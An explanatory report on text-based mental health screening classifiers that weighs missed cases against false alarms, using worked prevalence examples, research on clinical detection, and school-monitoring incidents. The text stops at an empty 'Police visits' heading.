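# Missed cases and false alarms in automated mental health screening from text

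## What a screening classifier does and the two errors it can make

Mental health screening is a quick check of many people to find those who need a fuller assessment, and it does not give a diagnosis. Traditionally, a nurse asks a few set questions or the patient fills in a symptom checklist. Health bodies disagree about how widely to screen. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe one such disagreement in the United States in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, wants behavioural health services to ask every patient over 12 about suicidal ideation (thoughts of killing oneself, with or without a plan or intent), while the Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care.

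Over two-thirds of people who die by suicide had no contact with professional mental health care in the year before, according to a finding cited in *Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025). Many people who never tell a doctor about their distress write about it on forums or to chatbots. No staff could read all that text, so developers build classifiers, which are programs that give a piece of text a score and raise an alert when the score is high enough.

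### From text to score to alert

Cerebral, an American telehealth company, receives thousands of patient messages a day, many of them about appointments or medication. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe how the company picks out the ones from patients in crisis. Every ten minutes a script collects the new messages and compares each with a list of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness". Messages that match nothing on the list go no further. For the rest, the script counts phrases of one to five words and gives less weight to those that turn up in every kind of message. A logistic regression then combines the weighted counts into one score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tutorial on Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, give the formula:

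score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of phrase weights for the message, w holds one coefficient per phrase, and b is a constant. Cerebral's model learned w and b from 1,202 messages that people had labelled as crisis or non-crisis. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it can be read as the probability of a crisis if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often crises occur.

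The last step is applying a threshold, the score above which the tool raises an alert. Cerebral set it at 0.01. Any message that scored above that appeared in a Slack channel, where a crisis specialist read it and marked the alert as right or wrong. Messages below it stayed in the ordinary queue for staff to read later. Response times had averaged over nine hours; with the system running, the daily median was between 8 and 13 minutes.

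Newer tools use language models instead of phrase counts but follow the same steps. In *Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews*, Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2025) split each transcript into pieces of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) because the transcripts were too long for some of their models. They computed a list of numbers for each piece and averaged the lists before classifying. They also gave a large language model transcripts and the symptom criteria for PTSD, asked it for a 0 or a 1, and converted its raw scores for those two answers into a probability.

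Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, used a cruder score. To audit Ash, a mental health chatbot, they ran a language model four times over each conversation and counted how many runs reported signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The audit also shows that choosing the threshold is a separate decision from choosing the model. In September 2025, one such run out of four was enough for a flag, and the team flagged 576 of 10,000 conversations. That produced more false flags than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so for December the team required three runs, with the same model and prompt, and flagged 224 of 10,000.

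### What gets a score

A screening classifier may score a post, a message, a conversation or a person, and the meaning of an alert depends on which. On social media, it usually scores a single post. The classifier in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) identifies posts that disclose suicidal ideation, which is not the same as identifying writers who are at clinical risk over time. A post can also be hard to interpret on its own. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) separates explicit statements of wanting to die from implicit ones, such as a remark that the world would be better off without the writer.

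A classifier applied to interviews or health records produces one score per person. Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, scored each clinical note of 27,241 American veterans separately, then averaged the scores for each patient. Clinicians write these notes, so they include what the patient said only as the clinician reported it, if at all.

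A classifier for chatbot use could score single messages, whole conversations or users, and the rate of suicidal signs depends on what one counts. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. In a later post, OpenAI added that signals can be spread across messages, which is a reason to score whole conversations.

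### Detecting, diagnosing and predicting

Papers in this field report recall and precision for tasks that have little in common. *Detection* means determining whether a text shows a present state. *Diagnosis* is a clinician's judgement that a person meets the criteria for a disorder. *Prediction* means estimating whether something will happen later, such as a suicide attempt or a death.

Blum and colleagues tested both detection and prediction on the same Dutch forum for adolescents. Their best detector flagged 91% of the posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or behaviour (its recall), and 92% of its flags were right (its precision). They then removed those posts and tried to predict which users would go on to write one, based on what they had written and replied to beforehand. Recall fell to 71% and precision to 10%. Fewer than 4% of the users went on to write such a post, whereas 28% of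 the posts in the detection test expressed suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

Prediction of attempts and deaths is harder still. Levy and colleagues matched each veteran who died by suicide with living veterans of similar estimated risk, and the best model using notes alone reached an AUROC of 0.644. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Matching on risk makes the task harder than it would be in an ordinary clinic. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records, and judged the accuracy too low for screening. They excluded studies whose only outcome was suicidal ideation, so their conclusion does not show whether detection works. A good detection result is also no evidence that a tool can predict an attempt.

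People confuse detection with diagnosis because of how researchers label their data. In Chen and colleagues' study, "PTSD" refers to a result on the PTSD Checklist, a questionnaire participants filled in after the interview. That result is the study's reference standard, the judgement treated as true when testing the tool. Their prompt also left out exposure to a traumatic event, a criterion that must be met for a clinician to diagnose PTSD. A high score from such a model means the person would probably score high on the questionnaire.

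### The four outcomes, with numbers

Against a reference standard, every person screened ends up in one of four groups. A true case with a flag is a true positive (TP), and a true case without one is a missed case, or false negative (FN). A non-case with a flag is a false alarm, or false positive (FP), and a non-case without one is a true negative (TN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

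- Recall, or sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true cases that the tool flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.
- Precision, or positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are true cases.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / everyone screened.

Suppose a service screens 100,000 people and 1,000 of them (1%) are true cases. It can run its classifier at a higher threshold (setting A) or a lower one (setting B). The last column repeats setting A for a condition one-tenth as common.

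| | Setting A, 1% prevalence | Setting B, 1% prevalence | Setting A, 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| True cases flagged | 900 | 980 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 19,800 | 4,995 |
| Total alerts | 5,850 | 20,780 | 5,085 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 4.7% | 1.8% |

Going from setting A to setting B finds 80 more people and adds 14,850 false alarms, or about 186 for each extra case. The average for setting B is much lower, about 20 false alarms per case found, because it includes the 900 cases that setting A already finds with 5.5 false alarms each. The last 80 cases account for three-quarters of all the false alarms at setting B.

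Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is not a useful measure here. Setting A is 95% accurate, but a tool that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate and miss all 1,000 cases. Zhang and colleagues warn against using accuracy where cases are rare for this reason. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who are non-cases, has a similar flaw because it is 99.9% for setting A but would still be 99% for the tool that flags nobody.

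### Why rare conditions make most alerts false

Recall uses only the true cases in its denominator, and specificity only the non-cases. Precision mixes the two groups, so it depends on their relative size. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A quicker calculation uses the positive likelihood ratio, recall / (1 − specificity), which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a case than a non-case. Multiplying the odds of being a case before screening by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. Setting A has a ratio of 18. At 1% prevalence, the odds start at 1 to 99 and become 18 to 99, a probability of 15%. At 0.1% prevalence, they start at 1 to 999 and become 18 to 999, so about 98 of every 100 alerts are false, even though the classifier's recall and specificity haven't changed. Setting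 B has a ratio of 4.9, so a smaller share of its alerts are correct at any prevalence.

Spittal and colleagues calculated precision at a likelihood ratio of 10, the top of the range in their pooled studies. For suicide in the general population, which has a rate of 0.01% a year, precision is 0.1%. Among people discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm, 2% die by suicide within a year, and precision is 17%. In the same group, 16% self-harm again, and precision for predicting that is 66%.

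Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of cases than real traffic, which inflates precision. In Chen and colleagues' interviews, 30% of participants were positive, so setting A would have a precision of 88%. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient or Powerful?*, used 52,681 statements, mostly from social media. Of these, 20% were labelled "Suicidal", so setting A's precision would be 82%. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), whose posts all come from crisis-oriented Reddit forums, warns that its class proportions cannot indicate real base rates, alert volumes or precision in use.

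One way to raise precision when true cases are rare is to filter the messages first, so that true cases make up a larger share of what the main classifier processes. At Cerebral, only 0.55% of the 102,471 patient messages in the test month were true crises. A phrase list with a recall of 99% and a specificity of 91% narrowed these to a much smaller set, of which 5.7% were crises. The regression model then reached a precision of 66% on that set, with recall and specificity both at 97%. With the same recall and specificity on the unfiltered messages, its precision would have been around 15%.

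The other is very high specificity. When clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations, without seeing what the software had flagged, they found six true cases, or 1%, as in the worked example. The language model had flagged all six and five others, a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 55%. Six cases are too few to estimate recall precisely (the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%), but the false-alarm rate is more certain because it is based on 594 conversations.

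Specificity can also shift, because it depends on which non-cases the tool screens. In an earlier test, Cerebral's model had a specificity of 12% at the same threshold. Many of the test messages came from patients in the week before a recorded crisis, and their ordinary messages were much harder to distinguish from crisis messages than a note about an appointment would be.

### The claim that recall should come first

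Most builders of these tools consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. Blum and colleagues call their application life-critical and put recall above precision because they consider failing to identify a case far more harmful than having to check a false alarm. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) makes the same argument for telephone counselling: an unnecessary review may take a supervisor a few minutes, but missing a high-risk caller could have far more serious consequences. Stamatis and colleagues chose a threshold that favours recall because clinicians check the flags afterwards, and OpenAI accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall.

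Ding and colleagues want high recall but add that false positives can lead to stigma and unwarranted intervention. According to *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, a study of an emergency department serving American Indian communities, adequate performance depends on the intended use, the resources available and the tolerance for each error.

The general claim is that missing a person in need is worse than raising a false alarm, so recall should count for more than precision. This reasons from a comparison of one miss with one false alarm to a conclusion about a whole tool, which produces the two in very unequal numbers. Anyone who prefers setting B to setting A at 1% prevalence is judging one missed case to be at least as bad as 186 false alarms. At 0.1% prevalence, that number rises to nearly 1,900.

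## What a missed case costs

The claim that recall should come first depends on four premises:

1. Many people with depression, PTSD or suicidal thoughts go unrecognised.
2. Failing to recognise them does grave harm, and some of it is irreversible.
3. A flag leads to help that works.
4. A false alarm is cheap to correct.

Blum and colleagues argue from the premises that a miss is serious and a false alarm does little harm, while Chen and colleagues start from the number of people with PTSD whom doctors overlook. The conclusion needs all three premises and a fourth, that help follows a correct flag. A miss does little harm if a doctor would have found the person the same week anyway, and a correct flag gains nothing if no help follows it. The cost of a missed case is therefore the harm that a flag would have prevented, which is usually less than all the harm the person suffers.

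### How many cases go unrecognised

General practitioners (GPs) provide most of the care for depression, but they miss about half of cases. *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (Mitchell, Vaze and Rao, 2009) pooled 41 studies covering 50,371 patients. Each study compared the GP's unaided judgement with a structured or semi-structured diagnostic interview. GPs recognised 47.3% of the depressed patients and recorded depression in the notes of 33.6%.

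Nineteen of the studies measured both kinds of error. At the average prevalence of 22%, a GP who sees 100 patients identifies 10 depressed people, misses 10, and wrongly judges 15 others to be depressed. False alarms therefore outnumber missed cases in general practice even without software. GPs were also more accurate when they assessed patients over three to twelve months, so some patients missed at one appointment get a diagnosis at a later one.

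Recognition is much worse in some places. *Under detection of depression in primary care settings*, a review of low- and middle-income countries, found that clinicians detected no depression in four of twelve country-level reports and less than 12% of cases in another five, although most of these studies used a questionnaire as the reference standard. In England, researchers interviewed 3,084 people aged 17 or 18 and classed 243 as depressed. According to *Assessing and predicting adolescent and early adulthood common mental disorders*, GP records identified between 3.7% and 24.3% of the depressed group, depending on how broadly the researchers defined a recorded case. Some of those missing from the records may never have gone to a GP about their mood, so better-trained doctors wouldn't have helped them.

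*Prevalence, Detection and Correlates of PTSD in the Primary Care Setting* (Greene, Neria and Gross, 2016) found six studies of how often primary care physicians detect PTSD, with detection rates from 0% to 52%. Specialists also miss many cases. *Undetected post-traumatic stress disorder in secondary-care mental health services* (Zammit, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 29 studies in which researchers screened psychiatric patients for PTSD and then read their clinical notes. In the median study, a third of patients met the criteria on screening, but the notes recorded PTSD for only 11.5% of those patients.

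Chen and colleagues write that around 30% of PTSD cases in primary care go unrecognised. The figure appears to come from Zammit and colleagues' review, and if so, Chen and colleagues misread it. The review found that 28.6% of *all patients* in specialist care had undetected PTSD. Among the patients who had PTSD, close to nine in ten were undetected. The true proportion may be somewhat lower, because 13 of the studies screened with self-report questionnaires, which also pick up some people without PTSD. Even so, the case that PTSD often goes unrecognised is stronger than Chen and colleagues made it.

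The value of a screening tool depends on how many people it finds whom clinicians overlook. Suppose a GP recognises 50 of 100 depressed patients and a classifier has a recall of 90%. If the classifier's misses are independent of the GP's, it will flag about 45 of the 50 patients the GP overlooked. If both find the obvious cases and struggle with the same less obvious ones, it will flag fewer. Chen and colleagues' results suggest some overlap. When they asked their language model to reason step by step, it found 93% of the people with the most severe PTSD symptoms and 64% of those with the mildest, and they note that clinicians also find clear-cut cases easiest. Developers usually report recall over all true cases. Recall among the cases the existing service missed would be more informative, and it could be much lower.

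### Contact with services before suicide

Most people who die by suicide have had no recent mental health care, but most have seen a doctor. *Contacts with primary and secondary healthcare prior to suicide* (John, DelPozo-Banos and colleagues, 2020) compares the linked health records of people who died by suicide in Wales with those of living people of the same sex and age. In the week before death, 31.4% of those who died had contact with a health service, against 15.6% of the comparison group. Nearly three-quarters of those who died had contact in the final month, usually with a general practice. A systematic review cited in *Psychosocial and psychiatric factors preceding death by suicide* gives lower figures for GPs alone, 44% in the last month and 16% in the last week.

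People already in mental health care have even more contact with the health system. *Healthcare Contacts Prior to Suicide* (Del Pozo Banos, Lloyd and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,031 people in Wales who died within a year of seeing a mental health service. In that year, 98.3% had contact with some part of the health system, and 28.5% had contact because of self-harm.

John and colleagues read these figures as a large missed opportunity, but the comparison group shows how hard it would be to use. Wales has 3.1 million people and about 350 suicides a year, or roughly seven a week. Two of those seven people will have seen a health service in their last seven days. If about 15% of the population has some contact in a given week, those two are among more than 450,000 people. Staff recorded a mental health diagnosis at the last contact for only 9.8% of those who died, and self-harm for 2.5%. A classifier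 that reads clinical notes would have found little to flag in the rest, because staff had recorded neither.

### What people never disclose

A tool that reads text can only act on what people write, and many people at risk write nothing about it. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies covering 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. Each study had recorded whether people expressed suicidal ideation at some earlier assessment. Treated as a test for later suicide, expressed ideation had these properties:

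| | Psychiatric patients | Non-psychiatric settings |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46% | 22% |
| Specificity | 81% | 96% |
| Precision | 3.9% | 0.3% |

In primary care, the general population, prisons and the military, nearly 80% of the people who later died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. The pooled figures combine studies whose recall ranged from 0% to 97%.

Suppose that of 1,000 people who will die by suicide, 220 express suicidal thoughts somewhere a text classifier can read them. A classifier that catches 91% of such statements, as Blum and colleagues' detector did, would flag 200 people. Lowering the threshold until recall reaches 98% would add about 15 more, along with many false alarms. If 320 people disclosed their thoughts instead of 220, the original classifier would flag 91 more at the same threshold. The published recall would still be 91% or 98%, depending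 on the threshold, because the calculation leaves out people who wrote nothing.

The 22% figure is probably too pessimistic for software that reads continuously. The cohort studies followed people for nine years on average, and ideation comes and goes over short periods. McHugh and colleagues think it likely that many of those who died without earlier ideation developed it closer to their death. A classifier that reads every message has many more chances to detect it than a clinician who asks once.

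Shorter follow-up reduces missed cases but doesn't eliminate them. Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Suicide Risk Screening to Identify the Highest Risk Patients*, gave 2,744 patients at American military clinics the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire whose last item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Thirteen patients showed suicidal behaviour within 30 days, and five of them had answered "not at all" to that item. Thirteen is a small number, but a much larger study of children and adolescents in an emergency department had a similar result. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* reports that 495 of 19,653 patients received treatment for a suicide attempt, and only 36.6% of those 495 had screened at moderate or high risk.

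Some people deny suicidal thoughts because they fear what will happen if they admit them. Bryan and colleagues therefore also used 16 statements that leave out the word "suicide", such as one about pain that nobody could withstand. A classifier can look for such indirect signs too, but its precision may fall steeply, as it did when Blum and colleagues tried to predict suicidal posts from earlier ones.

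Some people tell only a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reported the death of a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about hers but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. A single case can't show how common this is, but it shows that a chatbot company may hold the only record of a person's suicidal thoughts. If its screening misses that person, no one else can catch the case.

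### How grave a miss is

Most missed cases of suicidal ideation do not end in death, the irreversible outcome that builders have in mind when they say that a miss is worse than a false alarm. In McHugh and colleagues' non-psychiatric cohorts, 0.3% of the people who expressed ideation died by suicide during follow-up. Among Bryan and colleagues' patients who gave any positive answer to the PHQ-9 suicide item, 4.1% had suicidal behaviour within 30 days, including attempts that they abandoned or someone interrupted. The average miss carries a small chance of a terrible outcome, together with distress that nobody responds to. A small chance of death can still justify many false alarms, but any comparison of the two errors has to use that chance rather than assume that every missed person dies. McHugh and colleagues add that clinicians should ask about ideation regardless of how well it predicts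 suicide, because people who express it are telling them how distressed they are.

PTSD causes a different kind of harm. Greene and colleagues found that it is associated with disability and impaired functioning, and Zammit and colleagues note that it worsens the outcome of other disorders, so a missed diagnosis can mean years of avoidable illness. But the condition remains treatable, and *Psychological interventions for posttraumatic stress disorder involving primary care physicians* lists several therapies with good evidence, including exposure therapy and EMDR (eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing). Someone diagnosed in June instead of January has lost five months, but treatment can still work.

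A service can make up for modest recall by screening the same patients repeatedly. Suppose it screens them for PTSD once a month with a classifier whose recall is 60%. If each month's result were independent, the service would flag 94% of cases within three months and over 99% within six. The true figures would be lower because misses are not independent. A person who writes guardedly in March will probably write guardedly in April. Repeated screening also increases false alarms. With a specificity of 95%, and again assuming independence, six rounds would flag about a quarter of the people without PTSD.

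When a suicidal crisis develops over a few hours, the person may send only one message, and an alert the next morning may be too late. Cerebral ran its classifier every ten minutes for this reason. High recall on each message is very valuable in these cases, provided that someone answers quickly.

The same cost ratio therefore can't work for both conditions. A team willing to review 186 false alarms to find one more person in a suicidal crisis has no reason to accept the same number for one more person with PTSD, whom it could find next month. Depression is in between, because most episodes allow time for a second look but some involve suicidal thoughts. If one tool scores all three, each needs its own threshold, and the suicide threshold should depend on the urgency of the message as well as the diagnosis.

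### The cut-offs clinicians already use

Clinicians accept many false alarms from their own questionnaires, because they follow a positive result with an interview. The usual cut-offs reflect that.

Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams developed the PHQ-9 and validated a score of 10 or more out of 27 as a sign of major depression. The PC-PTSD-5 asks people who have been through a traumatic event five yes-or-no questions, and three yeses is a common cut-off. The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) tool asks young patients in emergency departments four questions, and one yes counts as a positive screen.

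| Questionnaire | Positive result | Looks for | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 10 points or more | Major depression now | 88% | 88% |
| PC-PTSD-5 | 3 of 5 | PTSD now | 95% | 85% |
| ASQ | 1 of 4 | High score on a longer suicide questionnaire | 97% | 88% |
| PHQ-9 suicide item | Any answer above "not at all" | Later death by suicide | 80% | 70% |

If one patient in ten is a true case, more than half of the positive results in each of the first three rows are false alarms. This is tolerable when the next step is a conversation with a clinician already in the building. For the PC-PTSD-5, the cut-off also affects which patients are missed. In a later sample of veterans, a cut-off of four yes answers balanced missed cases and false alarms better overall, but it missed many of the women with PTSD, for whom a cut-off of three worked better.

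The last row comes from *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* (Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues, 2017), a review that makes the preference for recall explicit. They asked for a recall above 80% and a specificity above 50%, so an instrument could pass while flagging almost half of the people who would never attempt suicide. They argued that missing more than one in five of the people who would attempt it was unacceptable for an outcome this serious, though they admitted that the thresholds were arbitrary.

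None of the 15 instruments they assessed met even this lenient standard. The SAD PERSONS scale, a checklist of risk factors, had a recall of 15% for later attempts and a specificity of 97%. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule, which emergency departments use after self-harm, had a recall of 97% and a specificity of 20%. Someone who considered only recall would choose the Manchester rule, but Runeson and colleagues rejected it. It flags four out of five people who will not make another attempt, so it hardly helps a department decide whom to see first.

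The PHQ-9 suicide item came closest. They marked it down because the plausible range for its recall went as low as 66%.

To reduce false alarms, Bryan and colleagues looked for a second question to ask patients who had already screened positive on the suicide item. Adding the statement about unbearable pain nearly doubled the share of positive screens followed by suicidal behaviour within a month, from 4.1% to 7.6%, and by their count it missed no additional patients. The second question let them keep a sensitive first question without sending everyone who answered yes to the same urgent assessment.

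### Whether a flag leads to help that works

In a study of 15,003 patients aged 8 to 18, screening for suicide risk at a paediatric emergency department more than doubled detection compared with usual care (DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues, 2019, *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*). Detection does not necessarily leave patients better off, and the best test of whether it does is a study called ED-SAFE.

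*Characteristics differentiating near-term multiple, distal multiple, and single suicide attempters* describes a study that eight American emergency departments took part in, in three consecutive phases. The departments first gave usual care, then screened every patient for suicide risk. In the last phase they kept screening everyone and gave patients at risk a safety plan (a written list of steps and contacts for use in a crisis), followed by telephone counselling over the next year. In all three phases, the researchers followed people with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt.

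Miller and colleagues published the main results in 2017. Within a year, 23% of participants in the usual-care phase had attempted suicide, compared with 22% in the screening phase and 18% in the phase with follow-up. Screening alone made no detectable difference. The follow-up phase had 30% fewer total attempts than the usual-care phase. The phases ran one after another, without random assignment, so other changes at the hospitals could account for part of the drop.

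The follow-up was also resource-intensive and difficult to sustain without research support, according to *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality*, which adds that many emergency patients receive poor care even after staff have identified their risk. A service that buys a classifier but adds no staff is closer to ED-SAFE's second phase than to its third.

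Other evidence for safety planning is encouraging. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* cites a pooled relative risk of 0.57 for suicidal behaviour among adults (95% interval 0.41 to 0.80), a 43% reduction. In a cluster trial across eight emergency departments, increasing both screening and safety planning also reduced later suicides and suicide-related visits by 43%. Because the departments increased both, the trial can't separate the effect of identifying people at risk from the effect of safety planning.

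When American veterans' hospitals combined safety planning with follow-up calls, suicidal behaviour over six months was 45% lower than at hospitals that did not offer the programme. The study was not randomised, though it is sometimes cited as a randomised trial. *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs then began extending the programme to all 140 of its health care systems. The evidence for young people is more limited. In one trial of a family crisis intervention that included a safety plan, 92% of patients received follow-up care, compared with 76% under usual care, but attending an appointment is a weaker outcome than avoiding an attempt.

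Gould and colleagues tested whether asking about suicide might plant the idea, which is one objection to screening. Their 2005 study randomly assigned half of 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State to a survey that included questions about suicide, and gave the rest the same survey without them. Two days later, the students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Among students with depression or a past attempt, those who had been asked seemed slightly better off. These results support clinicians asking directly about suicide when they follow up an alert. They do not show how people react to learning that software has read their messages, because the students knew they were filling in a survey.

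Guideline panels weigh this evidence differently for each condition. In 2023, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening all adults for major depression, as *A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis* notes. It did not recommend screening for suicide risk, because evidence was lacking either way. In 2013, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care advised against routine depression screening for adults at average risk, citing the lack of good evidence that it helps and the risk of false positives. The Department of Veterans Affairs screens its own primary care patients for PTSD to shorten delays in treatment, according to its *Screening for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) in Primary Care*. It has a population with a high rate of trauma and its own clinics to send people to, and few forum or chatbot operators have either.

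The emergency department trials may not generalise well because their patients were at very high risk. ED-SAFE's follow-up reduced the share of people who attempted suicide by five percentage points, so for every 20 such patients a department missed, about one more person would, on average, attempt suicide that year. Suppose that only 4% of the people a chatbot correctly flags would attempt suicide within the year, and that the same help reduced this by a fifth, as in ED-SAFE. The operator would then have to reach 125 correctly flagged people to prevent one from making an attempt, and would have to contact more if some never replied.

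## What a false alarm costs

The argument for recall also depends on false alarms being easy to correct. OpenAI alerts parents when a teenager using ChatGPT seems to be thinking about self-harm. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company accepts that some alerts will be wrong and considers that better than staying silent. It may be right if the result is an awkward conversation between parent and child. But the same mistake by a classifier could also lead a school to call the police, or a doctor to admit a child to hospital against the child's will, and those responses do far more harm.

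### Helpline messages and human reviewers

The mildest response to an alert is an automatic message with a helpline number. Under setting B in the earlier example, 19,800 of the 100,000 people screened would see the message unnecessarily. If each spent ten seconds on it, the total would be 55 hours, but hardly anyone would mind losing ten seconds. A service that does nothing else with its alerts can reasonably choose a very low threshold, although a phone number does less for someone in danger than a person would.

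Many services have a reviewer read each flagged text before anyone contacts the writer. Reviewing a single alert takes little time, but going from setting A to setting B adds 186 false alarms for each extra case. At five minutes each, reviewers would spend more than 15 hours to find one more person, and about 1,240 hours to find all 80. Most people would think 15 hours well spent on someone in a suicidal crisis, but the service would need enough staff time for all 1,240. Its reviewers would also read the private writing of 14,850 more people who did not need help.

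The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, was short of time when it introduced Gaggle, which uses AI to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use* reports that the district received nearly 190 alerts soon after the launch, many outside school hours. The superintendent and a board member said that too little training had left staff unprepared and overwhelmed.

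### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive many false alarms may start to ignore correct alerts. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2026) cites this problem, known as alert fatigue, as one reason clinicians struggle with suicide prediction tools, but does not measure it.

Other areas of medicine have better measurements of how clinicians respond to alerts. In 2006, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety warnings and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, because many warnings were irrelevant to the patient. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied automated reminders in primary care and found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same appointment. Suicide alerts are rarer and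 more serious than most reminders, so clinicians may keep paying attention to them for longer.

How many false alarms clinicians see depends heavily on how developers build the tool. Kitchen and colleagues trained models to predict suicide deaths from insurance claims in Maryland. A version trained on equal numbers of suicide deaths and living people found 81% of the deaths, but only one alert in 40 was correct. A version trained on the full sample, where deaths were rare, found 47% of them at the same threshold, and nine alerts in ten were correct. Someone who cared only about recall would choose the first version, despite its many false alarms. Suicide was about 16 times as common in the sample as in the general population, so either version would raise more false alarms in ordinary use.

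Fatigue weakens the argument for high recall because staff who receive too many false alarms can start to follow up fewer alerts and miss true cases. Suppose setting A flags 900 of the 1,000 true cases and staff follow up 95% of alerts, so they reach 855 of those people. Setting B flags 980 but produces three and a half times as many alerts. If the extra load reduces follow-up to below 87%, staff reach fewer true cases than they did at setting A, even though recall has risen from 90% to 98%.

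### Calls to schools, parents and chosen contacts

Almost half of American schoolchildren use school devices that monitor them for risk of self-harm or suicide, according to a New York Times investigation described in Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024). False alarms were common at one Missouri school, where students told the newspaper that the software flagged text messages about hunting trips and research into the Ku Klux Klan.

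Software companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, but the Lawrence school district kept its own records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Over 200 came from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". The alerts covered violence and nudity as well as self-harm, so the figures don't give the precision for suicidal thoughts. But about one alert in three deserved attention, which is better than the 15% in the worked example at 1% prevalence. Officials say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

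Most of these false alarms led to nothing worse than a conversation, which some school staff find useful. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that the software flagged about 10% of students within a year in Vancouver, Washington, where a school counsellor told the Associated Press that an alert gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. Districts can also catch some errors before they reach a school by involving the software company's staff. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* describes one such arrangement with GoGuardian, a competing product, and quotes a school police chief who believes that it helps students get the services they need.

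A few false alarms have much more serious consequences. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke in a school chat about killing Mexicans, after friends had teased her about her tan. Gaggle flagged it, and a state law required the school to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. According to her mother, officers arrested her the same morning, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. The alert concerned violence rather than mental health, but the case shows how a fixed rule can lead to a severe response to every alert without anyone asking what the child meant. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended.

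No one knows how often this happens. Researchers from RAND, a policy research institute, write in Time that there are no records of how schools and police respond to alerts, or of what happens to the students. An Associated Press report in The Independent says no independent study has shown that the software reduces suicide. In the same report, one of the RAND researchers said that more alerts would not help schools with too few counsellors.

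A false alarm can harm some children by revealing private information to their parents. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for trans people, says in *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* that many of its young callers are not out to their families, and that a rescue without their consent takes away their choice about whether to come out. This is a campaigning organisation's account of its own callers, so it can't show how often parents react badly. An alert that quotes a child's messages could tell parents a lot about the child, even if the child was never suicidal.

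OpenAI has tried to reduce this harm for adults. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets users choose someone to be notified of a possible crisis. The software first tells the user that it may notify this person, and a trained reviewer then checks the conversation. The notice says that self-harm came up in a worrying way but includes no messages. OpenAI admits that a notice may not reflect exactly what someone is going through, but a mistake does much less harm when the user has chosen the contact and knows that a notice may be sent. Teenagers have less control. Reviewers check their alerts too, but the alerts go to their parents unless the parents have opted out.

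### Police visits

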